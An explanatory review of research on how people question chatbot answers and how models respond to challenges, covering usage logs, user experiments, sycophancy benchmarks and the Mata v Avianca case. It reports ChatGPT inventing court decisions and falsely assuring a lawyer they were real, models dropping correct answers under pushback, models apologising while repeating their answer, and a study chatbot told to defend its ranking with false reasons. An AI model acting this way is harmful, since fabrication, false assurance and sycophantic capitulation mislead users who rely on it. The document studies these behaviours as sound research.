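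Researchers could learn more by recording belief after every message and noting whether each reply addressed the person's latest objection. They could also randomly assign the AI, after its first message, to answer the objection, add facts irrelevant to it, or rephrase what it had already said, keeping the length the same. Another group could read someone else's conversation, chosen to contain the same objections the reader had raised beforehand.

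| Measurement | If the AI answers objections well | If the AI wears people down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief after each reply | Changes mostly after replies that address the objection | Changes a little each round, whatever the reply says |
| Rephrasing instead of answering | Adds little | Adds about as much as answering |
| Reading a conversation with the same objections | Works about as well as taking part | Works less well, because the reader doesn't have to argue |
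| Asking people a week later why they changed their minds | They can say what answered their objection | They can't give a reason, and many have changed back |

Asking for a rating after every message might affect people's beliefs, since some would want to look consistent, so half of the participants should give ratings only at the beginning and end. The AI should also defend a true claim to some people and a false one to others, without making anything up. Good answers should be easier to give for the true claim, whereas wearing people down should work about equally well for both.

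Such an experiment would have to be large. Costello and colleagues had 700 people across their two main groups, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 4.6 points between the conversation and the message, but they observed a difference of only 2.8 points. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 2.7 times as many people, or roughly 950 in each group.

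## How often people question chatbot answers and what leads them to do so

In the persuasion experiments, everyone who had a conversation with the AI had to reply to it, but ordinary users can read an answer and leave. To see how often users question answers, Biswas and Lin examined 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. The pairs come from 98,007 conversations in two public collections. ShareChat contains conversations, mostly with ChatGPT, that users had shared publicly. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to let researchers record.

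A language model labelled the users' messages. It excluded about a quarter of them, mostly because the answer contained nothing to check or the message didn't engage with it. It labelled the other 368,644 as checking, challenging or accepting. "Where does it say that?" counts as checking. "The notice says Monday" counts as challenging, whether or not the user is right, and so does any message that both checks and challenges. Accepting covers any message that carries on from the answer without questioning it, even if the user doesn't say they agree.

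The 28.7 percent figure for checking and challenging is a share of these 368,644 messages. The share was 30.3 percent in ShareChat and 25.2 percent in WildChat.

### The share of all answers that people question

People question less than 28.7 percent of all chatbot answers. That figure corresponds to about 106,000 messages, or 22 percent of all the messages that Biswas and Lin labelled. Their data doesn't include answers that nobody replied to. If every conversation ended with one such answer, the share would fall to 18 percent, and including conversations that users left after a single answer would lower it further.

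The conversations may not be typical either. People might share a chat because the chatbot was brilliant or because it made a ridiculous mistake, and chats with ridiculous mistakes probably contain more objections than most. The labels also have errors. A human reviewer checked 200 messages with each label and agreed with 92 percent of the challenging labels, 89 percent of the checking labels and 81 percent of the accepting labels. Some messages labeled "accepting" may have been questions, but nobody measured how many questions the model missed.

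Chat records don't show private doubts or searches made elsewhere, so they can't prove that people believe the answers they don't question. Someone who asks for a source may believe the answer and just need a reference for an essay.

### Why some conversations contain so much questioning

Users questioned answers far more often in some conversations than in others. Biswas and Lin looked at 18,847 conversations with at least five relevant replies. In the 10 percent of conversations with the most questioning, users questioned the chatbot in at least 71 percent of those replies. If users had the same 28.7 percent chance of questioning the chatbot in every reply, fewer than 3 percent of conversations would reach that level.

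The subject of the conversation explains part of this. About 14 percent of conversations about technical help were in the top tenth, compared with 12 percent of those seeking information and 5 percent of those about writing. One likely reason is that people can test technical advice by following it. If the chatbot's code doesn't run, the user gets an error message and can paste it into the chat, whereas a birthday message drafted by a chatbot may contain no facts to dispute.

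Users challenged an answer 34.6 percent of the time after challenging the previous one, compared with 10.1 percent after accepting it. About three-quarters of this gap remained when Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of the messages within each conversation, so most of it comes from differences between whole conversations and only a little from one challenge prompting the next. After checking an answer, users accepted the next one 44 percent of the time, checked it 22 percent of the time and challenged it 17 percent of the time. The labels don't show whether the chatbot's reply gave users good reason to accept it.

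The wording of an answer gave little indication of whether the user would question it. When an answer expressed uncertainty, the ratio of checking to accepting was only about 10 percent higher. When the chatbot refused a request, the ratio of challenging to accepting roughly doubled. Biswas and Lin also tried to predict users' replies. Predictions based on features of the answer had an AUC of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, and those based on the topic, the type of request and the point in the conversation had an AUC of 0.59, which is still poor.

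### Authority without a link

About 32 percent of the answers in these conversations were counted as mentioning research, experts, reports or some other authority, but only 1.3 percent contained a web address, a ratio of 24 to 1. That ratio is inflated, because when a person reviewed a small sample of the counted mentions, only about two-thirds were genuine. Correcting for this lowers the ratio to about 16 to 1.

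The gap on users' screens was probably even smaller, because saved conversations leave out some of what people saw. For example, only 0.5 percent of Perplexity's saved answers contained a web address, though the search tool is known for displaying its sources. Even so, readers often have no quick way to check an answer that sounds well sourced.

### Who verifies, and where

In the browser-tracking experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 199 participants installed an extension that recorded the pages they visited outside the chat while they answered the six questions. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

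Ordinary websites were the most popular way to check an answer. Eighty-two people visited one for all six questions, 54 for only some, and 63 for none. Only about 40 percent ever wrote to the chatbot, although it was on the same page as the question. To someone reading only the chat record, the other 60 percent would have seemed to accept whatever it said.

| Way of verifying | People who never used it | Among people who trust chatbots more | Link with right answers |
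| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary websites | 32% | Less common | None |
| Other AI tools | 59% | Less common | More right answers |
| Writing to the chatbot | 60% | More common | Slightly more right answers |

People who trusted chatbots were more likely to write to this one and less likely to look elsewhere, so asking a chatbot about its answer may often be a sign of trust in it.

Participants were also about as likely to write to the chatbot, or to look elsewhere, when its answer was right as when it was wrong. This is a problem for the view that questioning protects people, which depends on people noticing a reason to doubt wrong answers in particular. The questions were obscure, though, and most participants said they knew little about the topics. People might be better at telling which answers to doubt on subjects they know.

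The experiment probably overstates how much people verify in everyday life. Every page had a search button, and participants knew the extension was recording them. Most people who started the survey dropped out when they learned they would have to install the extension, and those who stayed may have been unusually conscientious.

### Which checks went with right answers

People who generally consulted more AI tools got more questions right, and Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting other AI tools as an alternative to searching the web. But people did no better on the questions where they used more of these tools than usual, so those who used more overall may have just been better at finding things out.

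The evidence that writing to the chatbot helps is slightly better. People were a little more likely to get a question right when they sent the chatbot more messages than they usually did. Questioning may explain this, but people may also have tried harder on those questions in other ways. When the chatbot's answer was wrong, which is when questioning matters most, the benefit was too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

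Surprisingly, ordinary websites didn't help, but the choice of questions may explain this. Yazan and colleagues picked questions on which sources conflict, and had the chatbot give the most common misleading answer in the search results. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Bottlenose dolphins did so in a 2001 study, but a 2006 study of Asian elephants became more famous, and several sources wrongly put the elephants first. Someone who searched could easily find a page that repeated the chatbot's mistake. Web searches should help more when the chatbot invents something that appears on no website.

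The warm style didn't noticeably change how often people wrote to the chatbot or visited other sources, but it roughly doubled their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer. Someone with a 50 percent chance of agreeing with the neutral chatbot's wrong answer would have about a 67 percent chance of agreeing with the warm one's. Warmth increased agreement with right answers by nearly as much, although that result fell just short of statistical significance. It therefore seems to have made people more likely to agree with the chatbot in general, rather than worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Yazan and colleagues think warmth may sway people who have found conflicting information and aren't sure what to believe.

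### When the chatbot asks the questions

Chatbots increasingly ask users what they want before answering. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether these clarifying questions change how people treat the answer. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York, each with three strict requirements. The assistant first asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences. Everyone then read an answer of about 200 words and either accepted it unchanged or wrote down what they would ask the assistant to change.

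Each person saw one answer that met all the requirements and two that each broke one requirement. For example, an answer might meet the requirement for a lock that people could install themselves but give a delivery time of two weeks, when the lock had to be in place within one. The requirements stayed on the screen, so people could find the mistakes without looking anything up.

| | No clarifying questions | Clarifying questions |
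| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted unchanged, all answers | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted unchanged, correct answers | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged, answers with a mistake | 39% | 52% |
| Wrote a request for changes | 54% | 40% |
| Average time reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

People who had answered the questions felt that the assistant understood them better and saw less need to double-check its answers, although their general trust in it was no higher. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the assistant had used their replies to give answers that suited them better, and they made fewer requests about matters of taste. But as with the warm chatbot, people became more accepting in general. They also accepted more answers with mistakes, and the gap in acceptance between correct and faulty answers stayed about the same, at 22 points without the questions and 24 points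 with them.

People also accepted answers more often when the mistake concerned something the assistant had asked about, such as how to install the lock (60 percent), than when it concerned something else (43 percent). They may have felt that the assistant had already dealt with the matter, or may have seen their own preference in the paragraph and read no further. Zheng and colleagues can't separate these explanations. They cite an experiment in which Kim and colleagues found that showing sources can also discourage follow-up questions.

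At the end, the researchers explained each mistake and asked participants whether they had noticed it. When people said they had noticed the specific problem, they had left the faulty paragraph unchanged 24 percent of the time. This rose to 90 percent when they said they had only suspected that something was wrong, and 92 percent when they had noticed nothing. Some may have claimed a suspicion they never had. But if these reports are roughly accurate, people who doubt an answer rarely question it unless they can say what is wrong.

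Factual mistakes are probably even harder to notice. In a pilot study with 21 people, six found the broken requirement, but only one found a claim that contradicted the assistant's own sources.

### Teaching students to ask

Lessons about chatbots may encourage people to question them. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French school. Seventy-six had attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and go wrong, where they practised judging answers and improving their requests. Two days later, they and the 40 pupils who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested request to the chatbot, but half of these requests left out important information, making a vague or incomplete answer likely.

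After using one of the vague requests, pupils from the workshop asked a follow-up question 59.2 percent of the time, compared with 27.9 percent for the others. The school assigned whole classes according to its timetable, and the researchers had no earlier measure of science ability, so the groups may have differed from the start. The effect could also fade, since two days is a short time.

The pupils' judgements of correctness also seem to have improved. Both groups were more likely to call an answer correct when the request was well written, and this difference was larger in the workshop group. But the researchers didn't collect the chatbot's answers, to protect the pupils' privacy, so they could test only whether judgements matched the quality of the request, not whether a pupil was right about a particular answer.

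The workshop group's final scores were slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3. Among workshop pupils who used vague requests, those who asked follow-up questions more often also wrote better final answers, but this was not true in the other group. Perhaps the workshop taught pupils to ask more useful questions, but nobody recorded what they asked. Pupils also used follow-up questions mainly to complete vague answers, which is easier than catching a mistake stated confidently. Clerc and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Puppart and Aru in which a short course did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations.

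### People who doubted and gave in

Asking a chatbot questions can be part of how people come to accept its mistakes. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who used a chatbot to rank items for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarise an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted mistakes in the chatbot's answers and measured over-reliance mainly by how many ended up in people's finished work. They then used software to group similar stretches of activity and see which groups were associated with over-reliance.

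People who relied less on the chatbot often started by reading the task carefully, and edited what they pasted. In the ranking task, they tended to read its answer once and then rank the items themselves. Those who relied more on it pasted long passages unchanged, or went back to its answer for each item they ranked.

In the ranking task, nine people paused for a long time, then typed and deleted text in the chat as they wrote follow-up questions. Some of these questions were good objections, such as "But there is no air on the moon?" Only people who relied heavily on the chatbot showed this pattern. One participant wrote that they had discussed their disagreement with the chatbot, "and it convinced me".

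The researchers had told the chatbot to keep to its ranking and defend it with convincing but false reasons, so it held its position more firmly than a chatbot usually would. With only nine participants, the study can show that people sometimes raise good doubts and still accept a chatbot's mistakes, but not how often this happens. A count like the one by Biswas and Lin would record these people as sceptical users, even though they ended up accepting the mistakes.

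The kind of help people ask for may matter more than how much they ask. One participant who relied little on the chatbot asked it what conditions on the moon are like and how each item could be useful, then ranked the items alone. Others asked for a finished ranking and argued about the parts that looked odd. Someone who asks for facts first has a basis for judging the final answer, though the chatbot may get those facts wrong too.

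### Making people think first

Before chatbots became common, researchers had tried to make people think harder about AI advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) describes an experiment in which people looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI, which participants could not question, identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, make their own decision first, or wait 30 seconds. The researchers call these obstacles "cognitive forcing functions".

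When the AI was wrong, people who faced an obstacle chose its ingredient 48 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for those who saw its advice immediately. They found the right ingredient 27 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent. But people without any AI found it 49 percent of the time, so the obstacles prevented slightly less than half of the loss in accuracy. The three obstacles didn't differ significantly from one another.

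An AI can also encourage people to think by asking them questions. Danry and colleagues (2023) found that people judged logical claims more accurately when AI systems presented their explanations as questions than when they gave ordinary explanations. These questions differ in purpose from the clarifying questions about the smart lock. As Zheng and colleagues point out, they are meant to make people reason about an answer, whereas clarifying questions are meant to find out what the user wants. An assistant could use both, for example by asking at the end whether the proposed delivery date meets the deadline.

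### The cost of extra doubt

People may not welcome the effort of thinking harder. With a 30-second wait per question, someone who asks 20 questions a day would spend ten minutes a day waiting. Participants in the meal experiment rated the system as more complex when it had an obstacle. Those who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that relies on user ratings might remove the designs that protect people best.

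The benefits were also unequal. Buçinca and colleagues compared people who enjoy effortful thinking with those who enjoy it less. Both groups became better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. But on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, the obstacles clearly helped only those who enjoy effortful thinking, raising their success from 2 to 11 percent.

Extra doubt can also lead people to reject right answers. Overall, people found the right ingredient 57 percent of the time with the obstacles and 56 percent without them. Since the obstacles helped people do much better when the AI was wrong, people must have done slightly worse when it was right. The published averages imply a fall from about 72 to 67 percent. If those rates held for an AI that was right 95 percent of the time, the obstacles would lower people's overall accuracy by about 4 points. This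 estimate is rough because the fall is small and could be due to chance.

Yazan and colleagues found a similar trade-off. When people thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, they were better at rejecting its wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones, and overall they were slightly less accurate. But they rated the difficulty after answering, so some may have called a question too hard because they had just disagreed with the chatbot.

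Training may reduce this drawback. In the French school, pupils who hadn't taken the workshop scored about 4 points lower out of 20 when they replaced a good suggested request with their own than when they used it. Pupils who had taken the workshop also replaced some good requests, but their scores weren't lower when they did.

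## What a chatbot's reply to a challenge reveals about its first answer

Someone who questions a chatbot still has to decide what its reply means. In 2023, Schwartz, an American lawyer, asked ChatGPT whether a court decision it had described was real. His client, Roberto Mata, was suing the airline Avianca, and Schwartz wanted precedents showing that an airline's bankruptcy could pause the time limit for suing. ChatGPT supplied them and his firm cited them in court, but at least six did not exist, according to the *Mata v Avianca sanctions order* (2023).

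When Schwartz asked about one of these, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, ChatGPT replied that it "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two legal databases. The clerk of the court that had supposedly decided the case confirmed that the decision was not authentic. The judge found that Schwartz and a colleague had acted in bad faith, partly because Schwartz had already searched for the case without finding it and had not told the court. The two lawyers and their firm had to pay a $5,000 penalty.

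ChatGPT would probably have given the same reassurance about a real case. If so, its reply could not help Schwartz tell a real case from an invented one.

### How much a reply should change your mind

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. When a user challenges it, it stands by 90 percent of its right answers and 60 percent of its wrong ones. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

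| | Stands firm | Backs down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 right answers | 72 | 8 |
| 20 wrong answers | 12 | 8 |
| Chance that the first answer was right | 72 ÷ 84 = 86% | 8 ÷ 16 = 50% |

Before the challenge, each answer had an 80 percent chance of being right. Standing firm raises this to 86 percent, and backing down lowers it to 50 percent. The general rule uses odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

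odds after the reply = odds before the reply × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = chance of this reply if the answer is right ÷ chance of this reply if the answer is wrong

In this example, the odds that the chatbot's first answer is right start at 4 to 1. The chatbot stands by 90 percent of its right answers and 60 percent of its wrong ones, so standing firm has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 and raises the odds to 6 to 1. Backing down has a ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25 and lowers the odds to even. If the chatbot also stood by 90 percent of its wrong answers, both ratios would be 1 and its reply would give no information about whether the first answer was right.

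A reply can help the user find mistakes without making the chatbot more accurate. Even if the chatbot replaced all eight of the wrong answers it dropped with right ones, it would still have 80 right answers, because it also dropped eight that were right. But the user would now know to look up the 16 answers it dropped, half of which were mistakes.

When a more accurate chatbot backs down, its first answer is more likely to have been right. If 95 percent of its first answers were right and it reacted to challenges in the same way, 83 percent of the answers it backed down from would still be right. Someone who took backing down as an admission of error every time would mostly reject correct answers.

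### How often models keep right and wrong answers

Early chatbots often changed their answers when challenged. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) recounts a 2023 study by Laban and colleagues in which asking "are you sure?" made ten models change 46 percent of their answers on average. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues tested several kinds of objection. Simple objections led to the most corrections, while those that cited a source were the most likely to make models abandon right answers. A user with a mistaken belief and an official-looking reference could therefore be especially likely to persuade a chatbot to abandon a correct answer.

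Small models are still poor at keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones when challenged. The two models tested in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) dropped about 42 percent of their right answers under pushback and corrected only about 13 percent of their wrong ones. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) found that the gap between these two rates shrinks as models grow, and that models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) drop right answers about as often as they correct wrong ones.

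A larger model won't necessarily react sensibly, though. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer asked four models 200 maths and reasoning questions, then responded to every answer with either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!"

| Model | "Are you sure?": right answers dropped | "Are you sure?": wrong answers corrected | "You are wrong!": right answers dropped | "You are wrong!": wrong answers corrected |
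| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 9% | 23% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 14% | 71% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 23% | 8% | 35% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8% | 9% | 19% | 14% |

The counts don't include wrong answers that a model replaced with other wrong answers, so they give only limits on the likelihood ratios. When asked "Are you sure?", Gemini 3 Pro dropped two right answers and corrected seven wrong ones. So when it changed its answer, the first one was right at most 22 percent of the time, compared with 84.5 percent for all its first answers. Keeping its answer was much weaker evidence, raising the chance that the answer was right from 84.5 percent to between 87 and 100 percent.

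GPT-5.2 abandoned 72 right answers after the same question. It had given only 67 wrong answers in total, so at least 52 percent of the answers it abandoned were right. A user who assumed each change was a correction would have been misled more than half the time.

The wording of the challenge mattered as much as the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly kept its right answers after a question but gave up most of them after a flat contradiction, while GPT-5.2 was more likely to change its right answers after the question. To interpret a reply, users would have to know how that model reacts to that wording, and few do.

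Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found the same problem in newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. They used moral questions, so a change of answer was not necessarily a mistake. Models that gave way to a user with the opposite opinion were not generally the ones that gave way to a user who only expressed doubt. Opus 5 didn't give way in either case, even on questions where its own answers varied. A user can't talk a model like that out of a right answer, but also can't tell from its firmness whether the answer is right.

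Huang and Zhang also gave six of the models a task with right answers, in which they had to follow two counters through a short program and say whether one of them passed a threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points when the user stated the opposite view and 65 points when the user expressed mild doubt. It apparently did this by redoing the calculation. Without a challenge, 15 percent of its replies contained written calculations, compared with 70 to 91 percent under most of the polite challenges. The great majority of the challenged replies with calculations reached the right answer.

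Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any calculation. When the user stated the opposite view, it abandoned right answers about 16 percentage points more often than wrong ones, so for that model and task, backing down was a slight sign that the first answer had been right.

A reply that works through the problem again is therefore better evidence than one that only agrees or disagrees. But working already in the chat can also make a mistake harder to correct. When Huang and Zhang placed a calculation with one faulty step in the conversation, mild or firmer doubt overturned the wrong answer 29 to 41 percentage points less often than when the chat contained only the wrong number. Sonnet 4.6 still corrected the faulty calculation in 57 percent of replies to one challenge and 38 percent of replies to the other, and it abandoned a sound calculation in only 6 and 4 percent,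 respectively. At either pair of rates, if an answer had an 80 percent chance of being right before the challenge, that chance would fall to about 30 percent once the model backed down.

### Time to think, and arguments for the wrong answer

Models correct more of their mistakes when they have space to reason. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged four small open models' answers to multiple-choice questions and limited the length of their replies. With space for only about 70 words, one model, Qwen3-4B, dropped 8 percent of its right answers and corrected 12 percent of its wrong ones. With about ten times the space, it dropped 14 percent and corrected 43 percent. The longer replies raised its accuracy from 66 to about 72 percent, while the short ones slightly lowered it. Tests that allow only an immediate answer may therefore understate how useful challenges are.

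Lee gives a simple rule for whether a challenge makes a model more accurate overall. If *a* is the share of first answers that are right, *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects and *k* the share of right answers it drops, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

The challenge helps if the model's accuracy, *a*, is below c ÷ (c + k). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, this limit was 76 percent. On an easier set of questions, the model dropped only 4 percent of its right answers, which raised the limit to 93 percent, still above its accuracy of 86 percent. The most accurate models have few mistakes to correct, so a challenge helps them only if they almost never drop a right answer.

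Arguing against a model's answer is a harder test than expressing doubt. In *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026), seven models first answered a question correctly and then read an argument for a wrong option. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23 percent of its correct answers, and the rate across all seven models ranged from 17.5 to 97 percent. Longer arguments made little difference on average. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning modes, so the models might do better in ordinary use. They also didn't challenge wrong first answers, so the results can't show how much a changed answer reveals about whether the first one was right.

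In *SycoBench-600*, Sinha (2026) gave seven assistants both correct and incorrect suggestions and concluded that a model's readiness to change its answer doesn't show that it can distinguish correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

### Why models give way, and how they become stubborn

The usual explanation for why chatbots back down when challenged starts with their training on human approval. People compare pairs of replies and choose the better one, and the company trains its model to produce the kind they prefer. If raters like a gracious apology more than a firm defence of a right answer, the model learns to apologise. *Certainty robustness* cites a 2023 finding by Sharma and colleagues that people and automated raters sometimes preferred a well-worded agreeable answer to a correct one.

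This explanation must be incomplete. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after every stage of training. One test measured how often a model abandoned right answers as a user's objections grew stronger.

| Model | After learning from general text | After learning from example replies | After learning from preferences | Finished model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
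| SmolLM3 | 66% | 53% | 48% | 43% |
| OLMo 3 | 78% | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Tülu 3 | 59% | 51% | 45% | 46% |

All three models gave way most often before anyone had trained them to please people, and training on preferences made only OLMo 3 worse. On the other two tests, which covered agreeing with opinions and flattering the user, training on example replies usually made models more sycophantic. Large commercial models may differ, and their makers don't publish their training in this detail. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it was too flattering, which suggests that late changes to a model can have a large effect.

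Companies can train models to resist pressure, but this may also make them ignore good evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained small models on examples of keeping a right answer when a user suggests a wrong one. On a set of fact-checking questions, Llama-3.1-8B then abandoned right answers 33 percentage points less often. But it also corrected its wrong answers about 50 percentage points less often when the user supplied a passage containing the truth. Training models both to keep right answers and to correct wrong ones reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it.

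Lee found something similar by adjusting a model's internal activity instead of retraining it. One adjustment stopped Qwen3-4B from dropping any right answers when it had to reply at once, but it also corrected only 1.5 percent of its wrong answers, down from 14 percent. If a company reports only how rarely its model gives in, the model could also be failing to correct its mistakes.

Users can make a correction more likely by changing how they present evidence. Before this extra training, all four models that Ma, Zou and colleagues tested corrected more mistakes when the user introduced a passage as a reference note than when the user presented it as their own opinion. Qwen3-8B, for example, corrected 54 percent of mistakes when the passage was called a reference note and 40 percent when it was called the user's opinion.

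### What people conclude from the reply

Schwartz gave the court two accounts of his exchange with ChatGPT. In May 2023 he said that it had "assured the reliability of its content", which suggested that he had asked before relying on the cases and had believed the reply. In June he said that he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions, when he already suspected that the case was fake, and that he took the reply to confirm that ChatGPT had no regard for the truth. The judge thought the change of story undermined his credibility, so it is unclear what he believed. But either reaction is easy to imagine, and people may interpret a firm reply mostly according to what they already suspect.

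Some evidence suggests that people respond sensibly when a chatbot concedes. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who disagreed with the AI almost always kept their own answer after it conceded, which was reasonable because it hardly ever conceded when it was right. But it also rarely conceded when it was wrong, so a refusal to concede raised the chance that it was right only slightly, for example from 80 percent to about 81 percent. People still often accepted its wrong answers when it refused to concede, presumably because its arguments persuaded them.

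An apology is a less reliable sign of a mistake than a changed answer. One of Lee's models, OLMo-2 7B, opened 80 percent of its replies with a phrase such as "You're right" or "I apologize", yet dropped only 20 percent of its right answers. It often apologized or agreed and then repeated its original answer. Someone who read only the opening would think the model had admitted a mistake.

It is less clear how an apology affects trust in the chatbot's later answers. An apology might make a chatbot seem honest or incompetent. The experiments by Jones and colleagues and the admissions experiment, where the adviser could update its opinion, can't show which effect is stronger because they didn't vary apologies separately from changes of answer. Researchers could separate the two by giving people the same answer and objection, then randomly choosing whether the chatbot apologises and whether it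 changes its answer.

People may also take repetition as proof that an answer is correct. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed each of 19 people one GPT-4 answer to a question and two sets of ten answers. Participants didn't challenge the model, but for each set of ten, the researchers told them to imagine that they had asked on ten separate occasions. In interviews, some said that agreement between the answers made them trust the model more, and one said that if the main answer was always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google." The questionnaires showed no significant effect on trust, but the study was too small to rule one out.

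One question was a puzzle about which of three girls has an elder brother. Eight of the ten answers in one set began by naming Keira, although the puzzle says she is the oldest child in her family, so anyone who trusted the majority would have been wrong. But the answers contradicted one another, which made some participants suspicious. One said that after seeing a bunch of different answers, they thought "it has no idea what it's talking about".

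### Asking again, or asking someone else

Repeating an answer is good evidence that it is right only if the chatbot is less likely to repeat a mistake than a correct answer. Suppose a chatbot asked for someone's birthday would repeat a correct date 90 percent of the time and an invented one 10 percent of the time. If its first answer had an 80 percent chance of being right, hearing the same date again would raise that to 97 percent. But if the chatbot has learned a common misconception, it may repeat that 90 percent of the time too, in which case the repetition wouldn't change the chance that the answer is right.

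Asking again is better done in a new chat, because an answer already in the conversation influences the next one. Huang and Zhang measured this influence on moral questions where a model's answers varied. When the chat contained an earlier, less typical answer, the model switched only about half as often as independent answers would have differed, and even less often if the earlier answer came with reasons.

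Asking for a source can be more useful than asking for confirmation, which, as Biswas and Lin point out, can send the user back to the system that made the claim. But a source helps only if the user opens it. The invented *Varghese* decision had a page number in a real series of law reports, and its long list of citations made it look more scholarly. When the court looked up the cited decisions, it found that some did not exist and that others were real but didn't support what *Varghese* said.

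A second model can catch mistakes that it doesn't share with the first, but it is less help with misconceptions that both learned from the same sources. Giving the second model only the question, without the first model's answer or reasons, is probably best. Nikeghbal and colleagues found that arguments written by one model could lead another to abandon a right answer, so a user who carries objections back and forth may end up with whichever answer was defended more persuasively.

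Outside sources are potentially the best way to tell right answers from wrong ones, because their contents don't depend on what the chatbot said. Suppose a legal database contains 98 percent of real decisions and no invented ones. If a lawyer thinks a case has an 80 percent chance of being real and then can't find it there, the chance falls to about 7 percent. But Schwartz's firm had only limited access to federal cases. If its database held half of them, failing to find the case would lower the chance only to 67 percent, so he would have needed a more complete database to settle whether the case was real.

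The browser-tracking experiment by Yazan and colleagues can't show which of these methods works best, because participants chose their own. Websites often repeated the chatbot's mistake, so a second source is worth consulting only if it could have disagreed with the chatbot.

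## How confidence, citations and other signs of authority affect belief

The court decision that ChatGPT invented for Schwartz had a page number and a long list of citations, and when he asked whether it was real, ChatGPT answered that it was. Signs of authority like these can help readers if they accompany right answers more often than wrong ones. Otherwise they may just make people more willing to accept whatever a chatbot tells them, and less likely to question it. In most experiments on such signs, people could read an answer but could not get replies to questions about it.

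### Confident wording

In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an AI's answer 96 percent of the time when it began with "I am certain it's", 52 percent when it began with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 4 percent when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's".

Trusting a model's confident wording is sensible only if that wording reflects how often the model is right. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had three models answer about 7,500 exam questions in each of five languages, with a phrase showing how sure they were. In English, answers with a strong phrase were wrong 11 percent of the time for GPT-4o and 38 percent of the time for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate with strong phrases than with weaker ones, but the two Llama models were not. Strong wording was therefore little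 or no help in judging whether an answer was right.

The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati, with only the opening words of an AI's answer, and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on strongly worded answers 66 percent of the time in English, 55 percent in French, 62 percent in German and 79 percent in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues combine the two sets of results:

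over-reliance risk = share of strongly worded answers that are wrong × share of strongly worded answers that people rely on

For GPT-4o, this gives 11.3% × 66.3% = 7.5% in English and 14.9% × 78.9% = 11.7% in Japanese. These are rough estimates, because the error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography trivia. People also never saw the answers, and might have thought some were wrong if they had.

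Cautious wording may not work equally well in every language. GPT-4o hedged 59 percent of its Japanese answers and only about 4 percent of its English ones, which matches how speakers of the two languages tend to talk. But the same people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, presumably because they treated the hedge as ordinary politeness.

In everyday use, a model's answers seldom indicate its confidence unless someone asks. People rely on answers with no stated confidence even more than on emphatic ones, so a company would achieve little by only removing emphatic wording. It would have to make its chatbot express doubt when there is reason to. Steyvers and colleagues found that people get better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a model's wording matches its actual confidence.

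### "I'm not sure, but"

A September 2023 experiment tested two ways for an AI search engine to express doubt. In it, 404 Americans answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most participants also saw the AI's answers, half of which were correct. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". All participants could search the web.

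| | No AI | AI without hedges | "I'm not sure, but" | "There is uncertainty, but" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58% | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| Got the question right | 74% | 64% | 73% | 68% |
| Intention to trust the AI (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

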